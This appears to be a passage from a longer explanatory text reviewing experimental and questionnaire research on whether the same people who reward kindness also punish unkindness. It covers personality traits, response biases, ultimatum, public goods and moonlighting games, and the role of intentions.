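*Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) summarises earlier questionnaire studies that linked reciprocity to the Big Five personality traits. People high in agreeableness (a tendency to be kind and cooperative) or conscientiousness reported more positive and less negative reciprocity. People high in neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and bad moods) reported more negative reciprocity.

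Becker and colleagues summarize the German data slightly differently. Positive reciprocity went with higher scores on all five traits, including neuroticism. Negative reciprocity went with more neuroticism and with less conscientiousness and extraversion, and they do not list agreeableness among its correlates. Conscientiousness is thus related to the two kinds of reciprocity in opposite directions and neuroticism in the same direction, so their effects on the correlation between the two partly offset each other. Positive reciprocity's correlation with all five traits is a little suspicious, because people who tend to agree with any statement would produce the same pattern.

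Reciprocity is only weakly linked to personality. Becker and colleagues compared six personality measures with six preferences, including both kinds of reciprocity, in 489 students who made decisions for real money. Only 11 of the 36 correlations were larger than 0.1, and only one was larger than 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the differences between people, so a personality test can't replace measuring reciprocity itself.

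### Forgiving people and generous people

The HEXACO model, a six-trait rival to the Big Five, describes kindness in a way that looks much closer to the distinction between positive and negative reciprocity. Its honesty-humility trait is a tendency to treat people fairly even when one could get away with exploiting them. Its agreeableness trait is narrower than the Big Five's and means being patient and forgiving with people who have behaved badly. Someone can easily have one trait without the other. For example, an accountant who never cheats her clients might still refuse to forgive one who cheated her.

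Low agreeableness in this sense corresponds fairly well to negative reciprocity. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which forgiving people reported less negative reciprocity and accepted more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Honesty-humility is a poorer match for positive reciprocity. People high in it returned more money in a trust game regardless of how much their partner had trusted them, so they would presumably have been generous to somebody who had done nothing for them.

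Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of distinction in two studies with 560 participants in total. Participants divided money with a partner who had previously helped them, hurt them or had no history with them. Giving more to the partner meant keeping less in half of the games and cost nothing in the other half. On average, people showed positive reciprocity by giving more to partners who had helped them. Politeness, the part of Big Five agreeableness that involves respecting others and holding back aggression, was the trait with the most consistent effect. Polite people gave more in all the games, which suggests that politeness goes with goodwill towards people in general and not only with repaying kindness.

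Questionnaires are especially bad at separating goodwill from reciprocity. A man who would go out of his way to help anyone can truthfully agree that he does this for people who were kind to him, and he is likely to disagree with the statements about revenge. He would score high on positive reciprocity and low on negative reciprocity even if other people's behaviour made no difference to him.

This could hide a single sensitivity to how others behave. Suppose ρ is a person's sensitivity and g is his goodwill towards everyone, and that the two are unrelated across people. Goodwill makes him more willing to reward and less willing to punish:

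- positive score = ρ + g
- negative score = ρ − g

The correlation is exactly zero if ρ and g vary equally, as with emotionality and warmth in the earlier example. So the German result is compatible with people having a single sensitivity to kind and unkind treatment, but a single number can't describe their answers, because predicting both scores requires knowing both ρ and g.

### Whether biases could cancel a real correlation

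Habits of answering questionnaires could have a similar effect. Some people agree with whatever they read. In the German statements, agreeing always counts as being more reciprocal, so these people score high on both positive and negative reciprocity, which raises the correlation. Other people exaggerate their gratitude and play down their vengefulness to look good, which lowers it. Agreement bias alone would make the true correlation lower than the observed one, possibly below zero. Of these two habits, only the wish to look good could hide a positive correlation.

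A simple model shows how strong that wish would have to be. Let t be the share of the variation in each score that comes from real dispositions, a the share from agreement bias and d the share from the wish to look good. The rest is noise. If the biases affect both scores equally and have nothing to do with people's real dispositions, then

observed r = (true r × t) + a − d

The observed correlation is zero only if d equals true r × t plus whatever agreement bias contributes. Without agreement bias, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as zero if the wish to look good accounted for half as much variation as people's real dispositions do. A true correlation of 1 would appear as zero if the two accounted for equal amounts.

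These biases are stable habits, so they count towards a score's reliability. With the reliability of about 0.68 implied by the German figures, the wish to look good would have to make up the following share of all the variation in both scores:

- 34% to hide a true correlation of 1
- 23% to hide a true correlation of 0.5
- 11% to hide a true correlation of 0.2

Agreement bias would raise the second and third figures but leave the first at 34%. It is hard to believe that vanity accounts for a third of the differences between people's scores, but 11% is plausible, so the questionnaires are much better evidence against a strong correlation than against a weak one. Hiding a true correlation of any of these sizes would also take a coincidence, because the biases would have to be just the right size to bring the measured correlation within about 0.02 of zero.

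Women, older people and people with more education might really be more grateful and less vengeful, or they might care more about seeming that way. The differences between these groups therefore don't show how common the wish to look good is. The results from Fehr's trust game favour a real difference for age, at least in rewarding, because looking generous there cost money. Many people were also willing to admit to some vengefulness, since about half chose the middle of the scale and another tenth went higher. But the wish to look good can vary a lot between people even if it is weak on average.

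Better questionnaires could reduce the uncertainty. Statements such as "I let it go when someone insults me" would help identify people who agree with everything, because they would agree with that one too. Questions about helping or harming strangers who have done nothing would measure baseline goodwill. The SOEP has also repeated its reciprocity questions, most recently in 2025, so researchers can compare a person's positive score from one year with their negative score from another. This would remove the effect of a passing mood, but not of a lasting habit of making oneself look good.

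## Do the people who reward also punish?

Anyone can say in a survey that they repay favours, but in a game they have to pay to do it. Several research groups have had the same people decide, with money at stake, whether to reward and whether to punish others. Most found little or no connection between the two decisions.

The most direct comparison is between returning money in a trust game and rejecting low offers in an ultimatum game, since these are the usual measures of positive and negative reciprocity. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012), by Toshio Yamagishi and others, reports a series of experiments with both games. People's tendency to reject low offers was unrelated to how much they returned when someone trusted them. It was also unrelated to how they behaved in a prisoner's dilemma and in a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give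 another.

In 2014 Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand reported a similar result from more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, including games played an average of 124 days later. But their cooperation was unrelated to how much they paid to punish people who broke norms. The cooperation scores must be fairly reliable to correlate across four months, so noise in them can't explain the missing connection, though noise in the punishment scores could.

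Cooperation is broader than positive reciprocity, though. Someone who gives money away in a dictator game isn't repaying anybody, so a cooperation score mixes gratitude with general goodwill. As in the questionnaires, that goodwill could hide a single sensitivity to how others behave behind both rewarding and punishing. Most of the studies below have this weakness because they compare punishing with cooperation or generosity rather than with rewarding alone.

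### Why cooperators seem to do most of the punishing

Many researchers expected people who reward to also punish, because cooperators do much of the punishing in experiments. In Falk's prisoner's dilemma, cooperators punished defectors more often than other defectors did. Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019), in *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, found a similar gap in groups of three. Each member could keep 5 units or give 2 units to each member of the group, including herself. Some members could then spend 1 unit to take 3 from another. When that other member had defected, 24% of cooperators punished, compared with 10% of defectors.

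These comparisons have a basic flaw. A cooperator who faces a defector has lost money to someone who took advantage of her, while a defector who faces another defector hasn't. The cooperator therefore has more reason to punish, even if the two are equally vengeful.

In *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, Cheung (2011) put players in groups of three and gave each player 6 points, of which they could contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6. Under the strategy method, players decided in advance how much to punish the other two for each of the ten combinations of contributions those two might make. Half of the players punished in at least one case. They punished most when the target had contributed less than they had, and they punished more as the gap grew. High contributors therefore reacted most strongly, because others could fall furthest below them.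 Once Cheung accounted for these gaps and for what the third player gave, the punisher's own contribution made no significant difference.

Contributions are also a poor guide to people's dispositions, because they depend on fear of punishment and on what people expect others to contribute. A selfish student who puts in 15 of his 20 tokens to avoid a fine, and then angrily punishes somebody who put in 2, would count as evidence for strong reciprocity. A student who is willing to reciprocate but gives nothing because she expects the others to give nothing, and then punishes one of them, would look like a free rider who punishes.

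Weber and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring dispositions before anyone could punish. In their first study, 184 students in Nottingham stated how many of 20 tokens they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. One randomly chosen member's answers determined what that member actually contributed, so exaggerating was costly. The researchers classified 49% of the students as conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 27% as free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave. They left out the rest.

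The students then joined new groups and played a single public goods game, with or without punishment. Without punishment, conditional cooperators contributed 7.4 tokens and free riders 1.9, so the classification predicted behaviour well. With punishment, free riders contributed nearly as much as conditional cooperators.

A second study repeated the design with 272 students but varied the price of punishing. Each student learned only after contributing whether a token spent on punishment would destroy three tokens or one. The table shows how many students paid to punish when they met someone who had contributed less than they had.

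| Tokens destroyed per token spent | Free riders who punished | Conditional cooperators who punished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (first study) | 57% | 44% |
| 3 (second study) | 71% | 60% |
| 1 (second study) | 39% | 29% |

The free riders were slightly more likely to punish in every comparison, though none of the differences was statistically significant. They also reported about as much anger at low contributors as the conditional cooperators did. Weber and colleagues suggest that even people who are willing to exploit others dislike being exploited.

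The result hardest to reconcile with a single sensitivity is that 39% of the free riders who had the chance punished at a price of one for one. Punishing at that price does 1 token of damage for each token spent. Contributing does twice as much good, because each token a player contributes costs her only 0.6 tokens, after she gets 0.4 back, and gives the other three players 1.2 tokens between them. Someone with a single ρ who thinks punishing is worth it at one for one should therefore also think it worth contributing when everyone else does, unless he finds free riding more than twice as unkind as he finds contributing kind.

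The samples behind these percentages are small. Weber and colleagues' percentages and test statistics imply that only about 47 of the 98 free riders in the games with punishment ever met someone who had contributed less than they had. Across the three comparisons combined, about 53% of those 47 punished, compared with 45% of 157 conditional cooperators. The difference has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so free riders in general might punish up to 8 points less often than conditional cooperators or up to 25 points more often. The comparison excludes free riders who contributed nothing, because nobody could contribute less than they did. They may be less willing to punish than those who contributed something and then felt cheated.

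Burton-Chellew and Guerin (2021), in *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans shows that punishment is not an altruistic trait*, separated the fear of punishment from the experience of being surrounded by cooperators. They made a minority of their 420 participants immune from punishment but still able to punish others. On average the immune players learned to stop contributing, even though the people around them contributed a lot. Many immune players still kept punishing others. This is good evidence that people can punish without cooperating, but weaker evidence of negative reciprocity. The game had many rounds, and immune players received a share of what the others contributed, so they may have punished simply to keep the others contributing.

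### The same question in 16 cities

The largest test with repeated decisions comes from Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same*. They reanalysed an experiment in which 1,120 people in 16 cities around the world played a public goods game in fixed groups of four. Each group played ten rounds without punishment, then ten in which a player could punish another by spending 1 unit to take 3 from them. They compared how much people contributed in the rounds without punishment with how often they later punished low contributors.

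Within groups, the average correlation between rewarding and punishing was −0.01. The correlation varied widely from group to group, as expected with only four people in each, but the average across 247 groups has a margin of error of about ±0.07. In a new experiment with 160 people in Sweden, the average was 0.09, with a margin of error of about ±0.18.

This design keeps fear of punishment from affecting contributions, but other influences remain. A reciprocator who expects little from others would still contribute little. People also stayed with the same partners, so they could contribute early to encourage others and punish to make later rounds more profitable. These motives add variation to both scores that doesn't reflect either disposition.

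Comparing people only with members of their own group, however, has the advantage of removing differences between cities. Those differences could create a correlation even if rewarding and punishing were unrelated among people who live in the same place. Peysakhovich and Rand show how this might happen in *Habits of Virtue*. They had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each game had either a seven in eight chance of continuing after every round, which made cooperation profitable, or a one in eight chance, which made it unprofitable.

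In one experiment, 96 people played one-off games with strangers, and those who had already got used to cooperating gave more. In a separate experiment with 122 people, those used to cooperating were more willing to pay to punish people for being selfish towards somebody else. The two experiments had different participants, so they don't show that the most generous individuals also punished the most. But if half the people in a sample came from a cooperative environment and half from an uncooperative one, generosity and punishment would probably correlate across the whole sample.

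Molleman and colleagues tested whether people who follow others in cooperating also follow them in punishing. Participants said in advance whether they would punish someone if another player also did, and whether they would if that player didn't. Across two studies with 4,320 participants, most of those who could punish never did. Among the 584 who punished at least once, 43% punished only if the other player did, 32% punished either way and 25% punished only if the other player didn't. In a further experiment, these preferences were unrelated to whether the same people cooperated conditionally. So matching what others do isn't one general habit either. This is less relevant to Ana and Boris, because a person can be very vengeful without caring whether anyone else also punishes.

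### Rejecting an offer out of pride

A serious objection to the ultimatum game findings is that people may reject low offers for reasons other than wanting to punish. The impunity game tests this by changing one rule, so that the proposer keeps her share even if the responder rejects the offer. If she offers $2 out of $10 and he rejects it, she still keeps $8 and he gets nothing. Rejecting therefore costs only him and makes the outcome more unequal, so neither a wish to harm the proposer nor a dislike of inequality can explain it.

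Even so, about 30 to 40% of responders in three experiments rejected unfair offers in this game, roughly half the rate in the ultimatum game. Rejections were about as common in a private version, where the proposer never learned of them, so wanting to send the proposer a message can't explain most of them. The responders may have felt that taking the money would mean accepting an insult.

*Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* concludes from what participants said afterwards that rejecting an offer is an unspoken strategy for avoiding an inferior status, as it is among the Au and Gnau.

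If everyone who rejects in the impunity game would also reject in the ultimatum game, then about half of the people who reject in the ultimatum game would do so even if the proposer lost nothing. They may still want to hurt the proposer, since a person can be both proud and vengeful. The other half would reject only when the proposer loses money. Negative reciprocity predicts this, but so does a dislike of inequality.

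*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports a much bigger difference between the games. A third of responders rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game, but only 6.5% did in the impunity game. On those figures, only about a fifth of rejecters would give up money without affecting the proposer, and most rejections are about what the proposer gets. The share of rejections that pride can explain therefore seems to depend heavily on the experiment.

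Pride that is unrelated to how people reward others would act like noise. If it accounted for half of the variation in rejecting and negative reciprocity for the other half, a true correlation of 0.5 between the two dispositions would appear as 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35, which is still easy to detect in a large sample. Pride could hide the correlation completely only if the people who reject out of pride were less generous than average.

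*Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2017) argues that many of them are. The study tested 453 non-student adults from the suburbs of Tokyo. Participants played an ultimatum game over 1,500 yen (about $14) and a third-party punishment game, in which they watched someone divide 1,500 yen with another person and could pay to reduce the divider's earnings by four times what they paid. They also played seven other games, including prisoner's dilemmas, dictator games and a trust game. The researchers combined participants' choices in those seven games into a score for prosocial behaviour, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

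People who rejected at least one low offer scored 0.04, and people who rejected none scored −0.03. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.03, with a margin of error of about ±0.09, so it fits the 2012 result. But the scores looked very different when the researchers also took third-party punishment into account. (The score for people who did neither follows from the other averages.)

| | Rejected a low offer | Rejected none |
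|---|---|---|
| Punished for a third party | 0.35 (144 people) | 0.53 (61 people) |
| Did not punish for a third party | −0.33 (119 people) | −0.29 (129 people) |

Yamagishi and colleagues use "altruistic punishers" for the 144 people who did both and "spiteful punishers" for the 119 who only rejected offers. They argue that the two groups cancel each other out, so rejecting offers seems unrelated to being prosocial. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, also found both kinds of people in two large experiments. Some who rejected low offers divided money fairly when they chose the split, and others kept it for themselves.

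However, "spiteful" is probably too strong a word for the Tokyo group. Its members were hardly more selfish (−0.33) than the 129 people who never punished anyone (−0.29). Both groups stood out because they wouldn't pay to punish on someone else's behalf. Boris would also fit in the Tokyo group, and his retaliation isn't spite, because it depends on how people have treated him.

The researchers give two more pieces of evidence for their label. The spiteful punishers said they would get more satisfaction than the altruistic punishers from exploiting a cooperative partner. They also had a larger left caudate nucleus, a part of the brain involved in reward, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they enjoy seeing others suffer. The difference in brain volume was only just statistically significant (p-values of 0.035 to 0.044) and came from a search through many regions, so it is weak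 evidence. *Honesty mediates the relationship between serotonin and reaction to unfairness* (2012) suggests the opposite. Trusting and straightforward people rejected unfair offers more often, which the paper explains by saying that honest people show their frustration openly.

The Tokyo study also contains the best evidence for a connection between rewarding and punishing. People who punished on behalf of a third party scored 0.71 standard deviations higher on prosocial behaviour than those who didn't, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. Caring less about small sums probably doesn't explain this, because people who rejected offers also gave up money and were no more generous than others. Strong reciprocity may therefore describe people who enforce norms when they haven't been harmed.

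Punishing on behalf of a third party is a different disposition from retaliating for a personal wrong, although the two overlap. In Tokyo, 70% of the people who punished for a third party also rejected a low offer, compared with 48% of those who didn't. The link between third-party punishment and generosity may not hold everywhere, since Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand found that cooperation was unrelated to norm-enforcing punishment in a much larger sample.

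### Motives for paying to punish

Paying to reduce someone's earnings always makes that person lose money, so it looks like a clearer measure than rejecting an offer, but people may do it to make payoffs more equal, to get ahead or to teach a lesson. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, designed six games to separate these motives and had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play all of them.

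In most of the games, a participant started with 70p and another player could steal 20p from her. She could then pay 10p to remove 30p from the other player. The thief's starting amount varied. A thief who started with 10p had less than his victim after the theft (30p against 50p), one who started with 30p ended up level with her, and one who started with 50p ended up ahead, with 70p. Someone who wants to get back at a thief should punish all three, while someone who only dislikes having less should punish only the last. In other versions, a computer determined whether the theft happened, the thief stole from someone else, or paying 10p removed only 10p.

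The largest group, 43% of participants, punished no one in any of their 12 decisions. Another 129 people punished only the thief who ended up richer than them, and 136 punished both that thief and the one who robbed a third party, as they would if they wanted everyone to have the same amount. Only 50 people fitted any of the three patterns that Claessens and colleagues associated with revenge, deterrence or enforcing a norm, all of which involve punishing every deliberate theft from oneself. That count slightly understates how common retaliation was, because about 40% of participants fitted no pattern exactly, including some who punished every theft in all six games.

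On this evidence, much of what researchers record as negative reciprocity is a dislike of inequality. But a poor thief may also seem less unkind than a rich one. In the formula with ρ and k, k would then be closer to zero for theft by someone with 10p, so a moderately vengeful person would punish only the richer thief. The games can't separate this explanation from a dislike of having less. The stakes were also very small, and 38% of participants didn't believe their decisions affected anyone else's money.

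The study also measured how much people cared about others' payoffs by having them divide money with a stranger. People who cared more were more likely either never to punish or to punish in a way that fits wanting everyone to have the same amount. Generosity may therefore discourage most punishment while encouraging the kind that makes outcomes more equal, and a single total for punishment would combine the two effects. As in the Tokyo study, a correlation near zero could hide groups of people with different motives.

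Eriksson and colleagues tested whether people punish for the good of the group. In the 16 cities, people who punished low contributors most often also tended to punish high contributors, with an average correlation of 0.29. In the Swedish experiment, they added a version in which each player had a donor, another group member who decided how much of the player's money to contribute. A generous donor helped the group but left the player poorer. Among people who had punished low contributors but never high ones, 60% punished their donor at least once for giving too much, while 37% did so for giving too little.

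These people had seemed the most likely to be altruistic punishers, yet most were willing to punish someone for helping the group with the punisher's money. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that the tendency to punish isn't specifically suited to solving social dilemmas. The result fits negative reciprocity rather well, however, because a player whose money someone else has given away has a personal grievance. It suggests that the public goods game measures retaliation, and that retaliation has little to do with concern for the group.

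### How strong a connection could noise hide?

Many of these scores come from only one or a few decisions. The table below covers the studies that give enough detail to correct their correlations for noise. The calculation again assumes a reliability of 0.3 for both rewarding and punishing, so each corrected correlation is the highest value within the margin of error, divided by 0.3. The correlation for Weber and colleagues comes from the combined figures for free riders and conditional cooperators.

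| Study | Observed correlation | Highest true correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and colleagues, 16 cities | −0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.2 |
| Eriksson and colleagues, Sweden | 0.09 ± 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Weber and colleagues | −0.07 ± 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Yamagishi and colleagues, rejecting offers | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.4 |

The Swedish experiment is so small that it rules out only a near-perfect correlation. The other three are hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.5, the figure from Bowles and Gintis's model. The assumed level of noise is probably too high for two of them, because Eriksson and colleagues added up ten rounds of contributions and Yamagishi and colleagues combined seven games into one score. Rejections in Tokyo weren't random, since people who rejected any of the five low offers rejected 3.8 on average. If the scores are more reliable than assumed, the highest plausible correlations are lower.

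The calculation for Weber and colleagues is less secure than it looks, because it uses yes-or-no categories. Even if only conditional cooperators had punished, the correlation would have been about 0.5, not 1. But roughly 25 of the 47 free riders also punished. A few of them might have misunderstood the game or been misclassified, but this is unlikely to be true of half the free riders.

Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of a strong correlation between cooperating and punishing people for personal wrongs. A weak correlation, of perhaps 0.2, could easily have gone undetected. The correction also can't remove the effects of stable motives such as goodwill, pride or a dislike of inequality.

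## How strong each response is and how much it depends on intentions

The people who reward others are often not the ones who punish, but rewarding and punishing could also work differently within one person. Suppose a colleague deletes Ana's work on purpose. The strength of her response is how much she would give up to punish him. Her response depends on intentions to the extent that she would punish him less if he had deleted it by accident. Researchers have compared rewarding and punishing in both respects.

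If rewarding and punishing depended on intentions to different degrees, people would be using different information to decide whether to reward and whether to punish. That would be better evidence for two dispositions than a difference in average strength, since the strongest rewarders could still be the strongest punishers.

### The moonlighting game

*The Moonlighting Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) is named after an illegal worker who can do his job or run off with the money for materials. His employer can't take him to court without getting into trouble herself.

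Both players start with 12 talers, each worth half a German mark. The first player can give the second up to 6 talers, which the experimenter triples, or take up to 6 from the second. The second player can then return money, or spend up to 6 talers to destroy three times as much of the first player's money.

Abbink and his co-authors ran the game with 60 anonymous pairs at the University of Bonn. Of the 11 players whose partners took money from them, 10 punished their partners. This count leaves out one player who responded by handing over everything she had left. Of the 23 players who received the largest possible gift, 7 kept all of it. First players who took money ended up with about 5 talers on average, while those who gave money ended up with about 12. Abbink and his co-authors conclude that people punish hostile acts much more consistently than they reward friendly ones.

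The seven people who kept the gift probably understood it. In some pairs, the second player could first propose a non-binding deal. Four of the seven had done so, and each had proposed returning at least enough to make the payoffs equal.

However, the samples are too small to establish a difference. If people rewarded and punished equally often, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. The game also makes it cheaper to equalize payoffs by punishing a theft than by rewarding a gift. After a theft of 6 talers, the second player can equalize payoffs by spending 6, which leaves both players with nothing. After a gift of 6, the second player has 30 talers and the first has 6, so equalizing payoffs costs the second player 12.

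The provocations aren't equal either, since the largest gift brings the second player 18 talers and the largest theft costs her only 6. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, ran the same game with students in Zurich, and their averages show how much the choice of measure matters. (The costs below assume that nobody rewarded the theft or punished the gift.)

| | After losing 6 points | After gaining 18 points |
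|---|---|---|
| Change in the first player's earnings | −8.09 | +6.55 |
| Cost to the person responding | 2.70 | 6.55 |
| Change in earnings per point lost or gained | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Cost per point lost or gained | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Punishing looks somewhat stronger than rewarding when strength is measured by the effect on the other person, but rewarding looks more than twice as strong when it is measured by what the responder gives up. After adjusting for the size of the act that prompted the response, punishing is stronger on both measures, though by very different margins.

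### Keeping the outcome or the price the same

*Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (2008), by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and others, compares giving and taking that lead to the same outcome. According to Scientific American, some players started with $100 and gave part of it to a partner, while others started with nothing and took part of their partner's $100. Giving $50 and taking $50 both leave each person with $50.

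In five experiments, people repaid giving in equal measure but responded more selfishly to taking, even when the outcomes were identical. They also judged takers harshly. According to Keysar, someone who gives $50 seems more generous than someone who takes $30 and leaves their partner with $70. He concludes in Medical Xpress' *The more you take the more you lose* (2008) that taking escalates.

These results show that taking seems less kind than giving, but not that people are more sensitive to unkindness. In the formula with ρ and k, the difference could lie entirely in k. The partner's starting point also differs, since $50 is a gain for a partner who had nothing and a loss for one who had $100. People who respond by keeping more money for themselves give nothing up, so they are withholding help rather than showing negative reciprocity.

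Al-Ubaydli, Gneezy and colleagues (2010), in *Towards an understanding of the relative strengths of positive and negative reciprocity*, tested the widespread view that people respond more strongly to bad treatment than to equally good treatment. A manager could raise a worker's earnings by 15 points, lower them by 15 or leave them unchanged. The worker could then spend 5 points to raise or lower the manager's earnings by 20, so rewarding and punishing cost the same.

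In the anonymous version, managers couldn't tell how a particular worker had behaved in earlier rounds. The 60 workers punished 53% of unkind acts and rewarded 51% of kind ones, and the difference was far from statistically significant. After neutral treatment, they punished 17% of the time and rewarded 8%. Compared with that baseline, unkindness raised punishing by 36 percentage points and kindness raised rewarding by 43. But there were only 36 neutral acts, so the difference between the two increases means little.

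In another version, managers could recognise workers and choose whom to hire, and workers without a job lost 25 points. Workers now rewarded 84% of kind acts and punished only 34% of unkind ones. They had an incentive to do so, because rewarding a kind manager raised a worker's chance of being hired again by about 36 percentage points, while punishing an unkind one lowered it by about 25. People can therefore look much more grateful than vengeful in repeated games even if their dispositions haven't changed.

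Even 15 points gained and 15 points lost may not be equal provocations, because people tend to mind losses more than they enjoy gains. Suppose a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. If a kind act has a k of 0.5, the matching unkind act has a k of −1, and taking 20 points from the manager counts as taking 40. For a worker with a single ρ, the net gain is then

- from rewarding: ρ × 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 10ρ − 5
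- from punishing: ρ × (−1) × (−40) − 5 = 40ρ − 5

Rewarding is worthwhile for workers whose ρ is above 0.5, and punishing for those whose ρ is above 0.125. Unless very few workers had a ρ between those values, workers should have punished far more often than they rewarded. They didn't, so either losses don't count double when people judge how others have treated them, or people are less sensitive to unkindness than to kindness.

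The managers' motives were also asymmetric. A kind manager gave up 10 points, while an unkind one gained 15, so workers may have seen the unkind manager as greedy rather than malicious.

### Comparing choices with chance

Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that gratitude and resentment both require the other person to have acted by design (quoted in Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj, *Implications of Trust, Fear, and Reciprocity for Modeling Economic Behavior*). If he was right, both responses should be weaker when the other person didn't mean to help or harm.

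Experimenters test whether a response depends on intentions by comparing how people react to an act someone chose and to the same outcome produced by chance. Suppose Dana ends up with $6 of Carl's money. If Carl pays to punish her when she took it but not when she got it through a roll of the dice, he is responding to her intention. If he pays in both cases, he may just dislike having less than she does.

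In Offerman's *Hurting Hurts More Than Helping Helps* (2002), intentions affected punishment more than reward. People were 67% more likely to retaliate against a hurtful choice than against unintentional harm, but only 25% more likely to repay a helpful choice than unintentional help. Offerman suggests that a self-serving bias may be responsible. For example, someone who thinks she deserves good treatment may give others little credit for it but still blame them for treating her badly.

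Falk and colleagues point out two problems with this experiment. Repaying help greatly increased the players' total earnings, so some people may have repaid even accidental help for that reason. The random device also produced the outcomes at different rates than human players did, so people may have reacted partly to the odds.

Their own experiment avoids both problems. In the moonlighting game, returning money only moves it from one player to the other. For 23 responders, the experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of them to determine the first player's move. The odds matched how often players in Bonn had chosen each move, with a 24% chance of the largest gift and a 7% chance of the largest theft. Another 33 responders faced people who chose their own moves. These responders saw the same percentages, so both groups had the same expectations. Every responder stated in advance how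 they would respond to each of the 13 possible moves.

Intentions mattered a great deal, and about equally for both responses. When a dice roll determined the move, the average punishment for the largest theft fell from 8.09 points to 1.43, and the average reward for the largest gift fell from 6.55 to 1.39, both drops of about 80%. The share of people who ever punished fell from 55% to 22%, and the share who ever rewarded fell from 61% to 35%. The drop was 7 percentage points larger for punishing, but the margin of error on that difference is around 35 points.

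In the experiment, 40% of the responders who faced a person both rewarded and punished, 21% only rewarded and 15% only punished. The other 24% responded erratically, for instance by rewarding one gift and punishing a larger one.

These figures are hard to explain with a single sensitivity, ρ, to both kind and unkind acts. A point spent on punishing has three times the effect of a point spent on rewarding, but the largest gift is three times the size of the largest theft. If kindness is proportional to the amount, these differences cancel out exactly, and anyone with a single ρ should respond to both gifts and thefts or to neither. But 12 of the 33 responded to only one. General goodwill or ill will could also explain this. And because a single reward was enough to count someone as a rewarder, a few people may have been counted because of a mistake.

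*An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity*, by Al-Ubaydli and Lee, supports Offerman's conclusion with a different method. How kind an act is depends partly on what the person doing it expected to happen next, so Al-Ubaydli and Lee asked participants what they thought others expected them to do. After accounting for the answers, they still found that bad intentions provoked a stronger response than good ones.

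People also judge an act by what the other person could have done instead. In an earlier experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 44% of responders rejected a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves when the proposer could have offered 5 each. Only 9% rejected the same split when the proposer's only alternative was to keep all 10.

### Experiments that find no asymmetry, or the opposite one

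Cox and colleagues found that intentions mattered more for rewarding than for punishing. They ran the moonlighting game in Amsterdam with starting balances of €10, then gave other participants the resulting unequal balances without mentioning that anybody had chosen them. After a gift, 11 of 14 responders returned money, compared with 4 of 14 who had the same balances without a gift. After a theft, 5 of 13 punished, compared with 3 of 13 who had the same balances without a theft.

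All five people who received the most, €30, returned at least €10, while none of the five who started with the same advantage gave anything.

Intentions raised rewarding by 50 percentage points and punishing by 15. The 35-point difference has a margin of error of about 47 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that intentions affect rewarding more than punishing, either.

The cost of punishing may explain part of the contrast with Bonn. Making the payoffs equal after the largest theft cost the victim less than $2 in Bonn, about $4 in Zurich and just under $5 in Amsterdam. The share of people who punished fell in the same order, from 91% to 55% to 38%. The share who returned money after a gift showed no such trend, at 70%, 61% and 79%. Perhaps higher costs make people less willing to punish but not less willing to return a gift, the opposite of what the German questionnaire suggested.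 But three small experiments with different procedures are too little evidence to be sure.

Cox and Deck, in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives* (2005), found that intentions made no detectable difference to positive or negative reciprocity when nobody, including the experimenters, could link a choice to a person. In their trust game, a responder whose partner had trusted him could keep $20, or keep $12.50 and return $7.50. Four of 17 (24%) returned money, compared with a third of people who faced the same choice when no one had trusted them. In their ultimatum game, 8 of 39 responders (21%) rejected $2 out of $10 when the proposer could have offered half, and 3 of 13 (23%) rejected it when a coin flip picked the offer.

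The table compares the share of people who responded to a deliberate act with the share who did the same when there was no such act.

| Experiment | Rewarded, deliberate act | Rewarded, no deliberate act | Punished, deliberate act | Punished, no deliberate act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues | 61% | 35% | 55% | 22% |
| Cox and colleagues | 79% | 29% | 38% | 23% |
| Cox and Deck | 24% | 33% | 21% | 23% |

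The coin-flip group had only 13 people, so the punishment comparison in the last row has a margin of error of about 26 points and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Responders rewarded trust once Cox and Deck reduced what they call social distance, by using smaller groups and letting the experimenters see who had chosen what. About 75% of trusted responders then returned money, while the share in the comparison group stayed at a third. When the payoffs doubled but the choices stayed anonymous, 10 of 14 responders still kept everything, so higher stakes don't explain the change.

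Cox and Deck conclude that people reward others partly because someone is watching. But anonymity can't be the whole explanation, because people in Amsterdam readily rewarded gifts even though their choices were just as anonymous.

Cox and Deck conclude that the wider context matters for punishing. People rejected the unfair split more often in the earlier experiment by Falk and his co-authors, where they considered four versions of the game at once. Seeing the alternatives side by side may have made the unfair choice look more blatant. But Cox and Deck varied anonymity only in the game about rewarding and context only in the game about punishing, so their results don't show that rewarding and punishing depend on different things.

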